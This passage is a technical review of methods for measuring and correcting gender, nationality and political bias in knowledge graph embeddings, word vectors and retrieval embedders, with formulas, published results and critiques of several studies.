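If the measure captures something about the graph, two models trained on the same graph should rank professions similarly. Training ComplEx on all of Wikidata would have taken too much computation, so Fisher and colleagues trained it on FB3M, a smaller graph drawn from Freebase. "Nurse" again leaned female (score 0.152, with 185 women and 20 men), and "trumpeter" leaned male (score 0.161, with 346 men and 6 women). They also trained TransE on FB3M and published both sets of rankings. The two models' lists of the 20 most female professions have 12 in common, but their lists of the 20 most male professions have only four.

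*Diversity matters* applied the measure to 13 countries and regions in Wikidata, again with TransE and ComplEx, and found far less agreement between the two models. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the models' lists of the 20 most male professions did not overlap, and neither did their lists of the 20 most female professions.

In both Kenya and the United States, the models agreed about as much as would be expected by chance, although the study reports more agreement for places with less data, such as Kenya. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two lists together. For the top 80 Kenyan professions, the similarity was 0.70 for male and 0.63 for female. But the Kenyan data contained only 100 professions, so two random lists of 80 would have a similarity of about 0.67. The United States data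 contained 1,886 professions, so random lists would score about 0.02, and the actual values were 0.01 and 0.05.

Rare professions probably explain part of the contrast with FB3M. *Diversity matters* kept any profession with at least one man and one woman, and entries like "charlatan" and "erudite" appear at the top of its lists. Fisher and colleagues' cutoff of 20 people removes most such cases. Anyone who uses the measure should apply a similar cutoff and check the ranking with a second model.

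Keidar and colleagues compared the sizes of the scores instead of the rankings. They call this measure "translational likelihood" and computed it for four models trained on the Freebase benchmark FB15K-237. They also trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their vectors and calculated its demographic parity distance. This distance adds up the differences in how often the classifier assigns each profession to people with and without a given attribute value. Higher numbers mean more bias on both measures.

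| Model | Translational likelihood: gender | Language | Nationality | Demographic parity distance: gender | Language | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 1.566 | 0.824 | 0.724 | 0.127 | 0.190 | 0.280 |
| ComplEx | 0.047 | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 0.201 | 0.361 |
| DistMult | 0.208 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.289 |
| RotatE | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.277 |

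The translational bias scores of TransE and RotatE can't be compared directly, because they depend on the scale of each model's score function, which is arbitrary. RotatE's gender bias scores are less than a hundredth of TransE's, yet RotatE is more biased by demographic parity. Multiplying all the scores of a linear model by ten doesn't change its predictions, because the candidates stay in the same order. But the gradient becomes ten times as large, so the update moves the person's embedding ten times as far, and each unit of movement changes the profession scores ten times as much. Every bias score therefore grows a hundredfold.

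One could remove this effect by choosing each model's step so that the gap between "male" and "female" closes completely, then counting how many places each profession moves in the person's ranking, since ranks have the same meaning in every model. None of these studies used this method.

Comparing attributes within one model avoids the problem of different score functions, but the results still conflict. Gender has the highest translational score in TransE and DistMult, while language has the highest in ComplEx and RotatE. Demographic parity ranks nationality first and gender last in all four models. Keidar and colleagues suggest that the translational measure is more sensitive to the choice of model because it uses the model's score function. Demographic parity also has a weakness here, because the classifier was right only about half the time.

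The scores for single professions also show that zero is not always neutral. In ComplEx, make-up artist leaned most towards English speakers, as opposed to Hindi speakers, yet its score was −0.0021. Since this was the highest score, the step towards English must have lowered the score of every profession. This can happen when a step raises one value without lowering the other. Only the differences between professions are then meaningful.

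### A check against the US census

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, proposed the more thorough test mentioned earlier, which flips a person's recorded gender and retrains the model. Retraining for every person would take far too long, so they estimate the outcome with influence functions, which use the gradients and curvature of the loss to predict how changing one training example would change the trained model.

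For TransE with squared distances, their estimate for person $j$ and profession $p$ is

$$B_j \approx \frac{4}{n_j N}\,(e_p - e_j - r_{\text{prof}})\cdot(e_{\text{male}} - e_{\text{female}})$$

where $N$ is the number of triples in the graph and $n_j$ is roughly the number of triples that involve the person. With the same score function, the finetuning measure is proportional to the same dot product, apart from a constant, but does not divide by $n_j$. That is the whole difference between them. It makes sense to include $n_j$, because changing one fact out of 200 should move a person less than changing one out of 10. In the data for journalists, Du and colleagues found many people with a clearly male finetuning score and a flip score near zero.

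The estimate differs greatly from real retraining, though. To keep the formula short, Du and colleagues ignore interactions between vectors, so only the person's own vector changes after the flip. In real retraining, the vectors for the person's relatives, employers and profession would all shift a little too. Du and colleagues did retrain the model to check a related estimate, which predicts how a profession's bias changes after removing 500 to 5,000 triples, and the predictions correlated with the real changes at above 0.95. This result supports the general technique, but it does not test the gender flips.

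Du and colleagues also propose a measure for whole groups. It is the model's average error in linking women to a profession minus its average error for men, so a positive value means that the model links men to the profession more easily. "Soldier" scored 0.087 and "nurse" −0.098. "Animator" leaned female at −0.017, although the graph had 1,342 male animators and 235 female ones. Male and female animators may differ in more than gender, so the group measure has the same weakness that Fisher and colleagues saw in comparisons of pairs. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they also measure individuals.

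To see which measure best matches real employment, they paired professions in the graph with occupations in 2018 US census data and correlated the bias scores with the proportion of men. The group measure had the highest correlation, 0.67. The flip measure reached 0.61 and the finetuning measure 0.59 when the average gave men and women equal weight. When it gave every person equal weight, these correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.47, because one gender then dominates the average in most professions.

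A difference of 0.02 between flipping and finetuning is negligible, especially as the reported p-values imply a sample of only about 40 occupations. All three measures evidently detect something real, but the published comparison does not include a simple count of the men and women in the graph, so it does not show whether the measures do better than counting.

Du and colleagues' comparison with the census also leaves out the version of the measure that produced the results for bankers and nurses. Fisher and colleagues used dot products, which make the score equal to $(e_{\text{male}} - e_{\text{female}})\cdot e_p$ times the step size. Du and colleagues discuss this formula separately, as a method borrowed from word embeddings that may not suit TransE.

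### The update as a correction

Fisher and colleagues left debiasing to later work. Chuang and colleagues ran the only direct test of the update as a correction on knowledge graphs, using it as a baseline for their own method. They wrote their own version of the update, starting from trained TransE vectors, and ran it on three graphs: FB15K-237, one built from the Slovak social network Pokec, and one of players in American basketball. For the basketball graph, the sensitive attribute was nationality (US or not), and the model predicted salary groups instead of professions.

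In the table, the prediction gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the model predicts a given profession or salary. The accuracy gap is the same difference, measured only among people who have that profession or salary.

| Graph | MRR, before → after | Prediction gap, before → after | Accuracy gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 0.161 → 0.159 | 0.0124 → 0.0119 | 0.0181 → 0.0064 |
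| Pokec | 0.072 → 0.070 | 0.0004 → 0.0003 | 0.0012 → 0.0002 |
| Basketball players | 0.208 → 0.226 | 0.2571 → 0.0428 | 0.2490 → 0.2584 |

Five of the six gaps shrank, while overall accuracy fell only slightly on two graphs and rose on the third. These results are encouraging, but the Pokec result is weak evidence. With an MRR of 0.07, the model's first guess can be right at most 7% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap between the groups.

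Chuang and colleagues also measured the direct links between professions and genders (or salaries and nationalities), and all six of those gaps shrank too. This is odd because, as they argue themselves, making the vectors of people neutral should leave such links in place. Perhaps their version of the update also moved other vectors. They do not give the size of the step or say whether it differed from person to person, and they chose the settings for fairness. The experiment shows that some form of the update can reduce bias with little downside, but it does not show which form.

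### Audits since 2025

The finetuning studies date from 2019 to 2023, and more recent audits of Wikidata embeddings measure bias through prediction errors instead. Paramita Das, who led *Diversity matters*, also made this switch. In her 2025 study with Soni and colleagues, a classifier has to recover hidden professions from the vectors. Under this method, called AuditLP, an occupation counts as male-biased if the classifier recognises the men who hold it more reliably than the women.

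The gender differences were modest when averaged over all occupations and 21 countries and regions. With TransE, the classifier recognised 90% of the men and 86% of the women. The figures were 84% and 83% with DistMult, and 85% for both with CompGCN, a graph neural network. GeKC, the newest of the four models, had the largest gap, at 90% and 81%. The results varied much more for single occupations. For example, real estate broker was male-biased in the United States, and engineer, doctor and professor were male-biased in France, Germany and Spain.

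Many of these labels must be based on very few people. Das, Soni and colleagues included occupations with as few as two women. They hid the profession of half the people in each occupation and used a fifth of those people for testing, so an occupation needs about ten women for one to appear in the test.

Their main finding is that the biases divide the world into a Global North and a Global South. For each country, they counted how many occupations fell into each of five categories of bias, then grouped countries with similar counts. But a country with more recorded occupations has larger counts, whatever its biases, and Wikidata has far more data about rich Western countries. The grouping may therefore reflect the amount of data as much as the kind of bias. This would also help to explain why New Zealand and South Korea, both rich, were grouped with the Global South in the gender results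 for CompGCN and GeKC.

Counting mistakes can also make a poor model look fair. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) built a graph of 1.1 million people from Wikidata and trained graph neural networks to tell politicians from everyone else. Among the people with known labels, 77% of the men and 21% of the women were politicians, so a perfect classifier would have had a gap of 56 percentage points. A standard network had a gap of only 2 points, but its accuracy was 67.1%, and classifying everyone as a politician would have given about 66.8%. FairSIN, a method designed to reduce bias, raised the accuracy to 73.0% and the gap to 21 points. The finetuning measure avoids this particular problem because it uses changes in scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.

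Kronk's 2026 audit counts what Wikidata contains rather than measuring embeddings. Women made up 28.7% of the people with a stated gender, 11.2% of the physicists and 0.16% of the military commanders. Some professions look more balanced than in the copy that Fisher and colleagues used. The share of women was 81% among nurses, compared with 90% in the earlier copy, and 51% among activists, compared with 61%. The researchers collected the two samples differently, so not all of this difference is change over time, but a model trained on Wikidata today would probably not reproduce the 2019 scores.

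## Finetuning text embeddings towards one group

ATTRACT-REPEL, a 2017 method by Mrkšić and colleagues, trains word vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart, since ordinary training leaves words like "cheap" and "expensive" close to each other. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) uses attraction and repulsion to reduce gender bias in word vectors. Later work applies both to document vectors by finetuning the network that produces them.

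### Attraction and repulsion of word vectors

Kumar and colleagues wanted to separate words that are neighbours mainly because of gender, such as "nurse" and "mother". For each word with original vector $w$, they search for a new vector $w'$ that minimises

$$F = \tfrac{1}{8}F_{\text{repel}} + \tfrac{6}{8}F_{\text{attract}} + \tfrac{1}{8}F_{\text{neutral}}$$

The three parts are

$$F_{\text{repel}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}|\cos(w', n)| \qquad F_{\text{attract}} = \frac{1-\cos(w', w)}{2} \qquad F_{\text{neutral}} = |\cos(w', g)|$$

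The gender direction $g$ is the main direction shared by ten differences such as "he" minus "she". Repulsion pushes a word away from a set $S$ of suspicious neighbours. These are the words among its 100 nearest for which removing $g$ from both vectors lowers the similarity by more than 5%. Attraction has by far the largest weight and holds the word near its original position so that it keeps its meaning. Neutralization shrinks the word's component along $g$.

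The neutralization term is close to a two-sided update. For a word that leans male, reducing $\cos(w', g)$ moves it towards "she" and away from "he". The absolute value stops the movement at zero, the neutral point.

Kumar and colleagues applied the method to about 275,000 words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They left about 48,000 others unchanged, including names and words like "beard" that refer to gender by definition. Among the neighbours of "nurse", "woman" fell from 25th to 97th place and "mother" from 27th to 144th, while "nurses" and "midwife" stayed first and second.

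They also trained a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to. With the original vectors, it scored 76.2 on sentences that match a stereotype (a doctor who is "he") and 46.0 on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender switched. With the new vectors, it scored 61.4 and 61.8. The average hardly changed, so the system did not get better at the task overall, but it seems to have stopped using gender as a clue. Its score on a general test of the same skill fell slightly, from 66.5 to 66.2.

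Repulsion and neutralization fix different problems. A stereotyped word pair was the best match for "he" and "she" in 10.9% of test questions with the original GloVe, 1.1% with the full method and 7.3% without neutralization. Removing only repulsion from the full method lowered that figure to 0.2%, but raised a measure of gender-based closeness between words from 0.006 to 0.015. The pronoun test is better evidence than this measure, which was expected to improve under the full method because it counts neighbours by the same criterion that determines which ones the repulsion term pushes away.

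### A contrastive loss with two groups of documents

In a text embedder, where all vectors come from shared weights, the usual tool is a contrastive loss, which compares a query $q$ with some documents that should be close to it (positives, $d^+$) and some that should be further away (negatives, $d^-$). In ordinary training, the positives answer the query and the negatives do not. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, instead used documents about women as positives and documents about men as negatives. For each query, their loss is

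$$L = -\log\frac{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(q, d^+_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(q, d^+_k)/\tau) + \sum_{j}\exp(\cos(q, d^-_j)/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

With one document of each kind, this is the softmax loss that Fisher and colleagues used for graphs, with the gap $m = \cos(q, d^+) - \cos(q, d^-)$ divided by $\tau$. A training step with learning rate $\alpha$ is therefore the two-sided update on the weights $\theta$, with the same fading multiplier:

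$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{m/\tau}}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

Using several documents on each side changes little. The gap becomes the weighted average similarity to the positives minus the weighted average similarity to the negatives, and within each group the documents closest to the query get the most weight.

Because this loss contains no vector for "female", the network learns the group from whatever the positive documents have in common and the negative ones lack. If the documents about women are mostly about singers and the documents about men are mostly about generals, part of the update will favour singers. The subtraction cancels only what both groups share, much as it cancels the midpoint of the "male" and "female" vectors in a graph.

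Relevance should cancel in the same way, so Kim and colleagues needed documents from both groups that were relevant to each query. They searched each of three public collections three times, using the query alone, the query with an instruction to answer with a female name, and the query with an instruction to answer with a male name. They kept the top three results of each search, which gave nine candidates per collection. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each candidate contained information about a woman and whether it contained information about a man.

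The cancellation is probably imperfect. The starting embedder favours documents about men, so the results for the original question, which are likely the most relevant, will often be negatives. Training then weakens some of the embedder's preference for relevant documents along with the male association.

The loss also keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training continues past the neutral point and towards the positive group. How quickly this push weakens depends on the temperature. Kim and colleagues give $\tau = 50$, and since $m$ lies between −2 and 2, the multiplier $1/(1 + e^{m/\tau})$ would stay between 0.49 and 0.51. Contrastive losses normally use temperatures well below 1, so the 50 may be a factor that multiplies the cosine, which would make $\tau = 0.02$. The multiplier would then fall from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to less than 0.01 at $m = 0.1$. In both cases, the final bias depends on the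 amount of training, so one has to measure it afterwards.

### 120 versions of one embedder

Kim and colleagues wanted embedders with many levels of bias, so they finetuned 60 versions of GTE-base, a text embedder with 109 million parameters, for gender and another 60 for politics. The political versions used documents with conservative views as positives and documents with liberal views as negatives. Both sets of finetuning pushed against the original embedder's biases, which favoured men and liberal views.

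The gender task consists of questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", where either a man or a woman can be a correct answer. It has 172 training questions and 145 test questions on other topics. The political task has 600 training questions and 200 test questions about issues like the minimum wage, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from.

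The same bias score applies to documents and to answers:

$$b = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(b_1(s) - b_2(s)\big)$$

For gender, $b_1$ is 1 if the text is about a woman, $b_2$ is 1 if it is about a man, and each is otherwise 0. A text scores 1 if it is only about women, −1 if it is only about men, and 0 if it is about both or neither. For politics, a score of 1 means conservative and −1 means liberal. An embedder's bias is the average score of the documents it ranks first for each question.

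The political scores are noisier than the gender scores. When three people sorted 100 documents into left, centre and right, two of them agreed only 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 60% of the time.

To limit the damage to ordinary search, Kim and colleagues used two precautions. One was to train only the last one to four layers of the network. The other was WiSE-FT, which trains the whole network and then averages the new weights with the old ones:

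$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

They tried $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Together with plain finetuning of the whole network, this makes ten variants. They trained each variant with two learning rates and three training lengths, for a total of 60 embedders. Each embedder took less than two hours to train on one GPU.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and finetuned models. Finetuned models do well on data like their new training data but lose accuracy on other data, where the original model is stronger. Averaging the weights kept most of both advantages. An average of two good networks can be useless, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging works when the finetuned model's weights are still close to the original's, because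 accuracy then stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also averages weights, to combine the varied answers of an early training checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one.

For debiasing, $\lambda$ is also a step size that one can choose after training. A small $\lambda$ moves each gap $m$ by roughly that fraction of the full change, so a single training run yields a range of embedders. The bias score moves less smoothly because it depends only on which document ranks first. If a document about a man leads one about a woman by 0.82 to 0.80, a shift of 0.03 in the gap reverses their order, and the question's contribution to the score changes from −1 to 1.

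This may be why light finetuning was enough. Each validation question had two documents about men and two about women. The original embedder scored −0.52 on these questions, which means it ranked a document about a man first about 76% of the time. The finetuned versions scored up to 1.00, at which a document about a woman always ranks first. Many of them reversed the bias with little loss of accuracy on a small question-answering test based on Wikipedia, although accuracy dropped with heavier training.

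### Why the best embedder leans the other way

In a RAG system, the language model that reads the retrieved documents has biases of its own. Kim and colleagues therefore took 20 gender embedders and 20 political ones, spread evenly over the range of bias, and connected each to six language models. They describe the results with a straight line:

$$R = s\,E + L + \epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the system's answers, $E$ is the embedder's bias, and $L$ is the language model's bias when it answers without documents. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of a change in the embedder's bias that reaches the answers, and $\epsilon$ stands for everything else that affects $R$, such as poor or irrelevant documents.

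The system is neutral when $R = 0$, so the embedder needs a bias of

$$E^* = -\frac{L + \epsilon}{s}$$

If the rest of the system leans male, $E^*$ is positive, so the best embedder has to favour women. The table shows the bias of each language model on its own, the system's bias with the original embedder, and the embedder bias that makes the system neutral. The original embedder scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics on the test documents.

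| Language model | Gender: alone | Gender: system | Gender: best embedder | Politics: alone | Politics: system | Politics: best embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
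| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the best embedder has a reverse bias, although the one for Llama 405B on politics is almost neutral. The exception is Gemma 27B on politics, whose answers were nearly balanced from the start. Its best embedder still leans liberal, but less than the original.

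Kim and colleagues illustrate the correction with a question about who led a movement for civil rights. The original embedder retrieved a passage about Martin Luther King Jr., and Llama 405B named him. A finetuned embedder retrieved a passage about Rosa Parks, and Llama 405B named her. Both answers are correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the difference.

A line through the table's values for the original system and the neutral one gives a rough estimate of each sensitivity $s$. For Llama 8B and gender, the embedder's bias rises by 0.63 (from −0.25 to 0.38) while the system's bias rises by 0.62, so $s$ is about 0.98. The other gender values lie between about 0.8 and 1.1. For politics, the estimates are 1.0 for Llama 405B, 0.9 for Llama 70B, 0.6 for Llama 8B, 0.5 for Mistral, 0.3 for Gemma 9B and 0.1 for Gemma 27B. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models follow the documents so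 closely on gender because their safety training covered pronouns and job stereotypes but not the names of public figures.

The formula overstates the importance of the language model's own bias. Llama 405B has a political bias of −0.81 without documents. With a sensitivity of 1.0 and no $\epsilon$, the embedder would need a bias of 0.81 to offset this, but the measured value is 0.04. The $\epsilon$ term therefore offsets nearly all of the −0.81, so it is much more than noise.

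A different formula fits the political results better. Suppose the model follows the document in a share $s$ of cases and its own leaning in the rest, so that $R = sE + (1-s)L$. With a neutral embedder, the three Llama systems should have biases of about −0.34, −0.07 and 0, from the smallest model to the largest. The lines through the published figures give −0.24, −0.10 and −0.04. Under this formula, a strongly biased model is easy to correct as long as it follows the document.

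The gender results do not fit this formula, since the sensitivities are close to 1, yet a neutral embedder would leave the systems at −0.30 to −0.40. This is possibly because many Wikipedia passages mention no particular person, or both a man and a woman. Such passages count as neutral, but the language model then has to choose a name itself, and it tends to pick a man.

### What happens to search quality

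Kim and colleagues tested the best embedders on seven standard search tasks. They measured NDCG@1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the relevance of the top-ranked document. The original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders chosen to correct gender bias scored between 0.519 and 0.528, not a meaningful change. Those chosen to correct political bias scored between 0.481 and 0.526. The lowest scores were for Llama 8B (0.481) and Mistral (0.486), two of the models that needed the strongest reverse bias.

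The seven tasks cover subjects like medical research, finance and duplicate questions, so few of the queries ask for a person. The results show that the finetuning did not break the embedder in general, but they don't measure how well it still handles searches for people, such as famous physicists, where the finetuning has its main effect.

Kim and colleagues also tried two alternatives to finetuning. Projection could correct the bias too, but it reduced search quality much more. Picking at random among the top three or eight documents, with a preference for the closest ones, had no noticeable effect, because most of those documents were biased in the same direction as the first.

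### When the correction fails

The best embedder bias for one language model can be a bad choice for another. Mistral needs a political embedder with a bias of 0.53, while Llama 405B has a sensitivity of about 1.0 and needs a bias of only 0.04. Connecting Mistral's embedder to Llama 405B would replace the original system's liberal bias of 0.47 with a conservative bias of roughly 0.49.

Kim and colleagues give no way to find the right embedder without trying several. Testing them requires a set of questions and documents that resemble the real ones, and a language model with the same sensitivity as the one in use. The choice of documents seems to matter less, since the straight lines looked much the same on other document collections. They also looked much the same with a second embedder, E5-base-v2.

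Changing the embedder cannot make some systems neutral. An embedder's bias cannot exceed 1, so a solution exists only if the system's bias with a neutral embedder is no larger in size than its sensitivity $s$. For example, a system with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a bias of −0.5 with a neutral embedder would need an embedder bias of 1.67, which is impossible. Kim and colleagues found such a case in Qwen 2 7B, which has a strong liberal bias and very low sensitivity on politics. They suggest rewording the prompt so that the model relies more on the documents. Their political prompt already asks the model to base its answer on the document, so rewording it may not help much.

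Heavy finetuning causes a different problem when the mix of documents changes. Kim and colleagues built small collections with equal numbers of documents from both groups, then varied the mix and measured the bias in Llama 405B's answers. The bias rose linearly with the share of documents from one group when the system used the original embedder or the best one, but not when it used a heavily finetuned one. Presumably a heavily finetuned embedder finds documents from its favoured group even when there are few, so the mix hardly matters until there are none. The best embedder stayed close to neutral when the mix shifted slightly, which is reassuring for a collection that grows over time.

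A system with an average bias of zero can still have opposite biases in different topics. The zero also applies to only one attribute. Kim and colleagues suggest mixing the training data for gender and politics to correct both biases at once, but they did not try it.

The loss is symmetric between the two groups, so swapping them, with documents about men as the positives, would make the embedder more biased towards men. Kim and colleagues did not train in that direction, but the original embedder still has room to move from −0.52 to −1. Someone could do this on purpose with two hours of computing. The usual search benchmarks might not reveal it, because they changed little when the gender correction went the other way. Anyone who downloads a finetuned embedder would have to measure its bias directly.

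### Reordering documents instead

A RAG system can also control which group comes first without changing the embedder. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou et al., 2026) splits the documents into two groups, searches each separately and then decides how to combine the results. If the top document comes from the first group with probability $p$, the expected bias of the retrieved documents is $2p - 1$. Choosing $p$ therefore sets this bias directly, whereas with finetuning one can only measure the bias after training.

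Most RAG systems give the language model several documents, and those at the top may matter more than the rest. Zhao and colleagues extend the straight line to $k$ positions:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i E_i + L + \epsilon$$

where $E_i$ is the bias of the documents in position $i$ and $w_i$ is the sensitivity to that position. To estimate the weights, they ran each system with many different mixes of documents. The weights turned out to differ between models. Llama relied mostly on the first documents, while Qwen spread its attention more evenly on politics and favoured later documents on gender. Some weights were even negative with five documents, so a document about a woman in that position made a female answer slightly less likely.

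The method, called FARO, then looks for the most relevant ranking whose predicted bias is at most 0.1 in either direction. It gives each document an adjusted score for each position,

$$\text{relevance} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_i\,a$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $a$ is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The number $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\mu = -10$, 220 questions and a weight of 0.5, a document about a woman gains about 0.023 and a document about a man loses the same amount. This is again a two-sided change, but it acts on the scores and leaves every vector where it was. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$, finds the best ranking for each question separately, and keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

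The table shows the measured bias of the answers before and after reordering.

| Language model | Politics, 2 documents | Politics, 5 documents | Gender, 2 documents | Gender, 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.260 → −0.040 | −0.250 → 0.040 | −0.800 → 0.018 | −0.664 → −0.132 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.145 → −0.155 | −0.135 → −0.130 | −0.486 → −0.086 | −0.418 → −0.250 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.350 → 0.050 | −0.365 → 0.080 | −0.764 → 0.077 | −0.495 → −0.155 |
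| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.380 → 0.140 | −0.420 → −0.040 | −0.755 → −0.018 | −0.482 → −0.091 |

Including the runs with three documents, the bias ended within 0.1 of zero in 17 of 24 settings. Zhao and colleagues also count 17 of 24 settings where the straight line predicted the bias of mixes left out of the fit. The worst fit was for Gemma on gender with five documents, where the line explained only 40% of the variation.

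The loss of relevance was moderate. On a scale from 0 (the least relevant of 20 candidate documents) to 1 (the most relevant), FARO scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on politics and between 0.83 and 0.99 on gender. Gender was harder because the collection covered many more men than women, so the best document about a woman was often a worse match.

Gemma's political results barely changed, but its relevance score was 1.00 in all three settings, which means FARO left the most relevant documents in place. It apparently did so because the fitted line wrongly predicted that the bias was already within the limit.

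Refusals also make Gemma's gender results hard to interpret. A refusal counts as zero bias, and before the reordering Gemma refused 43% of the gender questions when given two documents and 54% when given five. Mistral refused every gender question when given no documents, which gave it a perfect score of 0. Zhao and colleagues warn that refusing is not the same as being fair. However, they report refusal rates only for the systems without FARO, so some of the improvement could come from additional refusals.

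Zhao and colleagues criticise finetuning as laborious and imprecise because it requires building a dataset, training the embedder and repeating the experiment to find the right bias. Their own method also requires many experiments. For five documents, they tested 243 mixes on 200 political questions, which required 48,600 answers from each language model. Kim and colleagues needed only 4,000 answers, from 20 embedders and 200 questions, but for a single document.

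The larger practical difference is that finetuning requires the operator to process the whole collection again, because a finetuned embedder produces new vectors for every document. A second language model with a different best setting needs its own set of vectors. Reordering avoids this, and the operator can adjust it in seconds. But it requires a group label for every document in the collection, including new ones, whereas finetuning needs labels only for the training examples. These labels are easy to get for biographies but not for political texts, where people agree on the label 64% of the time.

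Reordering the documents doesn't help either if the language model doesn't use them. After reordering them towards a target mix of groups, *Fair RAG* (2026) therefore estimates how much bias remains and makes small corrections to the model's output scores, without retraining anything. In a test on classifying people's occupations, this gave the smallest gap between groups of all the methods compared and kept most of the accuracy.

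## Side effects on other relations and topics

A knowledge graph embedding model gives each person a single vector and uses it to predict that person's job, languages, relatives and illnesses. A step that corrects the job predictions therefore changes the others too, by amounts that depend on the score function. Text embedders have no relation vectors, but correcting them on one topic can also affect other topics.

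### Why one association cannot change alone

The earlier formula for the change in a profession's score holds for every other relation too. In dot-product TransE, adding $\alpha d$ to a person's vector, where $d$ is again the "male" vector minus the "female" one, changes the score for any relation $r$ and any tail $t$ by

$$\Delta_{r,t} = \alpha\, d\cdot e_t$$

The relation vector does not appear, because it only adds the same amount, $r\cdot e_t$, to everyone's score for a given tail.

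The score of any tail with a gender component therefore shifts, whether the tail is a job, a voice type, a language or a cause of death. When a man's embedding moves to its neutral point, he loses part of his score for "engineer", but also for "tenor" and "prostate cancer". Tails with similar gender components keep their order. Paris and Lyon probably have about the same share of men among the people born there, so predicted birthplaces should hardly change. Latin might drop below Spanish as a predicted language, because most of the people recorded in a graph as writing in Latin are probably men.

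In dot-product TransE, the gender components of two people's vectors raise the score if the people have the same gender and lower it if they differ. Moving a husband to his neutral point roughly removes this penalty on his wife's score, which may improve spouse predictions. When the person is the tail, the relation vector also affects the change in score. For the triple (some company, founder, Anna), the change is $\alpha\, d\cdot(e_{\text{company}} + r_{\text{founder}})$, so Anna's score can shift even if the company's vector has no gender component.

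DistMult gives the relation more influence. The earlier formula for professions extends to any relation $r$ and tail $t$ as

$$\Delta_{r,t} = \alpha \sum_k \big(r_{\text{gender},k}\, r_k\big)\, d_k\, e_{t,k}$$

The product in brackets is the weight of each coordinate, so relations that share no coordinates with the gender relation keep their scores. A negative weight reverses the effect. The spouse relation can put a negative weight on a gender coordinate to capture the pattern that most recorded spouses differ in gender. Moving a person's embedding to the neutral point removes that information for that person. In ComplEx, the bracket becomes $r_k\,\bar r_{\text{gender},k}$, and again a relation is unaffected only if it uses none of the gender relation's dimensions.

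### An example with two coordinates

Suppose "male" is (1, 1) and "female" is (−1, −1), so $d$ = (2, 2). The profession "engineer" is (0.5, 0.1) and the voice type "tenor" is (0.2, 0.8). Suppose also that the DistMult weights are (1, 0) for the profession relation and (0, 1) for the voice relation, so each relation uses one coordinate. The table shows how a step of $\alpha$ = −0.1 changes a man's scores.

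| Model | Step | Change for engineer | Change for tenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| DistMult, gender weights (1, 1) | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| DistMult, gender weights (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | −0.10 | 0 |

In TransE, tenor's score falls more than engineer's, although engineer was the target. DistMult with gender weights (1, 1) does little better. Professions and voice types use different coordinates, but the gender relation uses both, so the finetuning step moves the man's embedding along both. Tenor keeps its score only when the gender relation gives zero weight to the coordinate that voice types use.

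Trained models are unlikely to keep gender separate from other relations. Gender helps predict a person's voice type, so training should give the voice relation large weights on the same coordinates that separate men from women. The update would then most disturb the relations that most legitimately depend on gender. Fisher and colleagues note that their measure works for any set of entities in a graph, although they report it only for professions. Before making a correction, one could compute $\Delta_{r,t}$ for every relation and inspect the largest changes.

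One can also adjust the step to protect a particular tail's score from changing. In the TransE example, removing from $d$ its component along the tenor vector leaves the direction (1.41, −0.35), which is perpendicular to tenor. A step of −0.1 along this direction leaves tenor's score unchanged and lowers engineer's by 0.07 instead of 0.12. But the gap between "male" and "female" then closes only about a quarter as fast, and each additional protected tail restricts the direction further. Professions whose vectors resemble a protected tail would get little correction.

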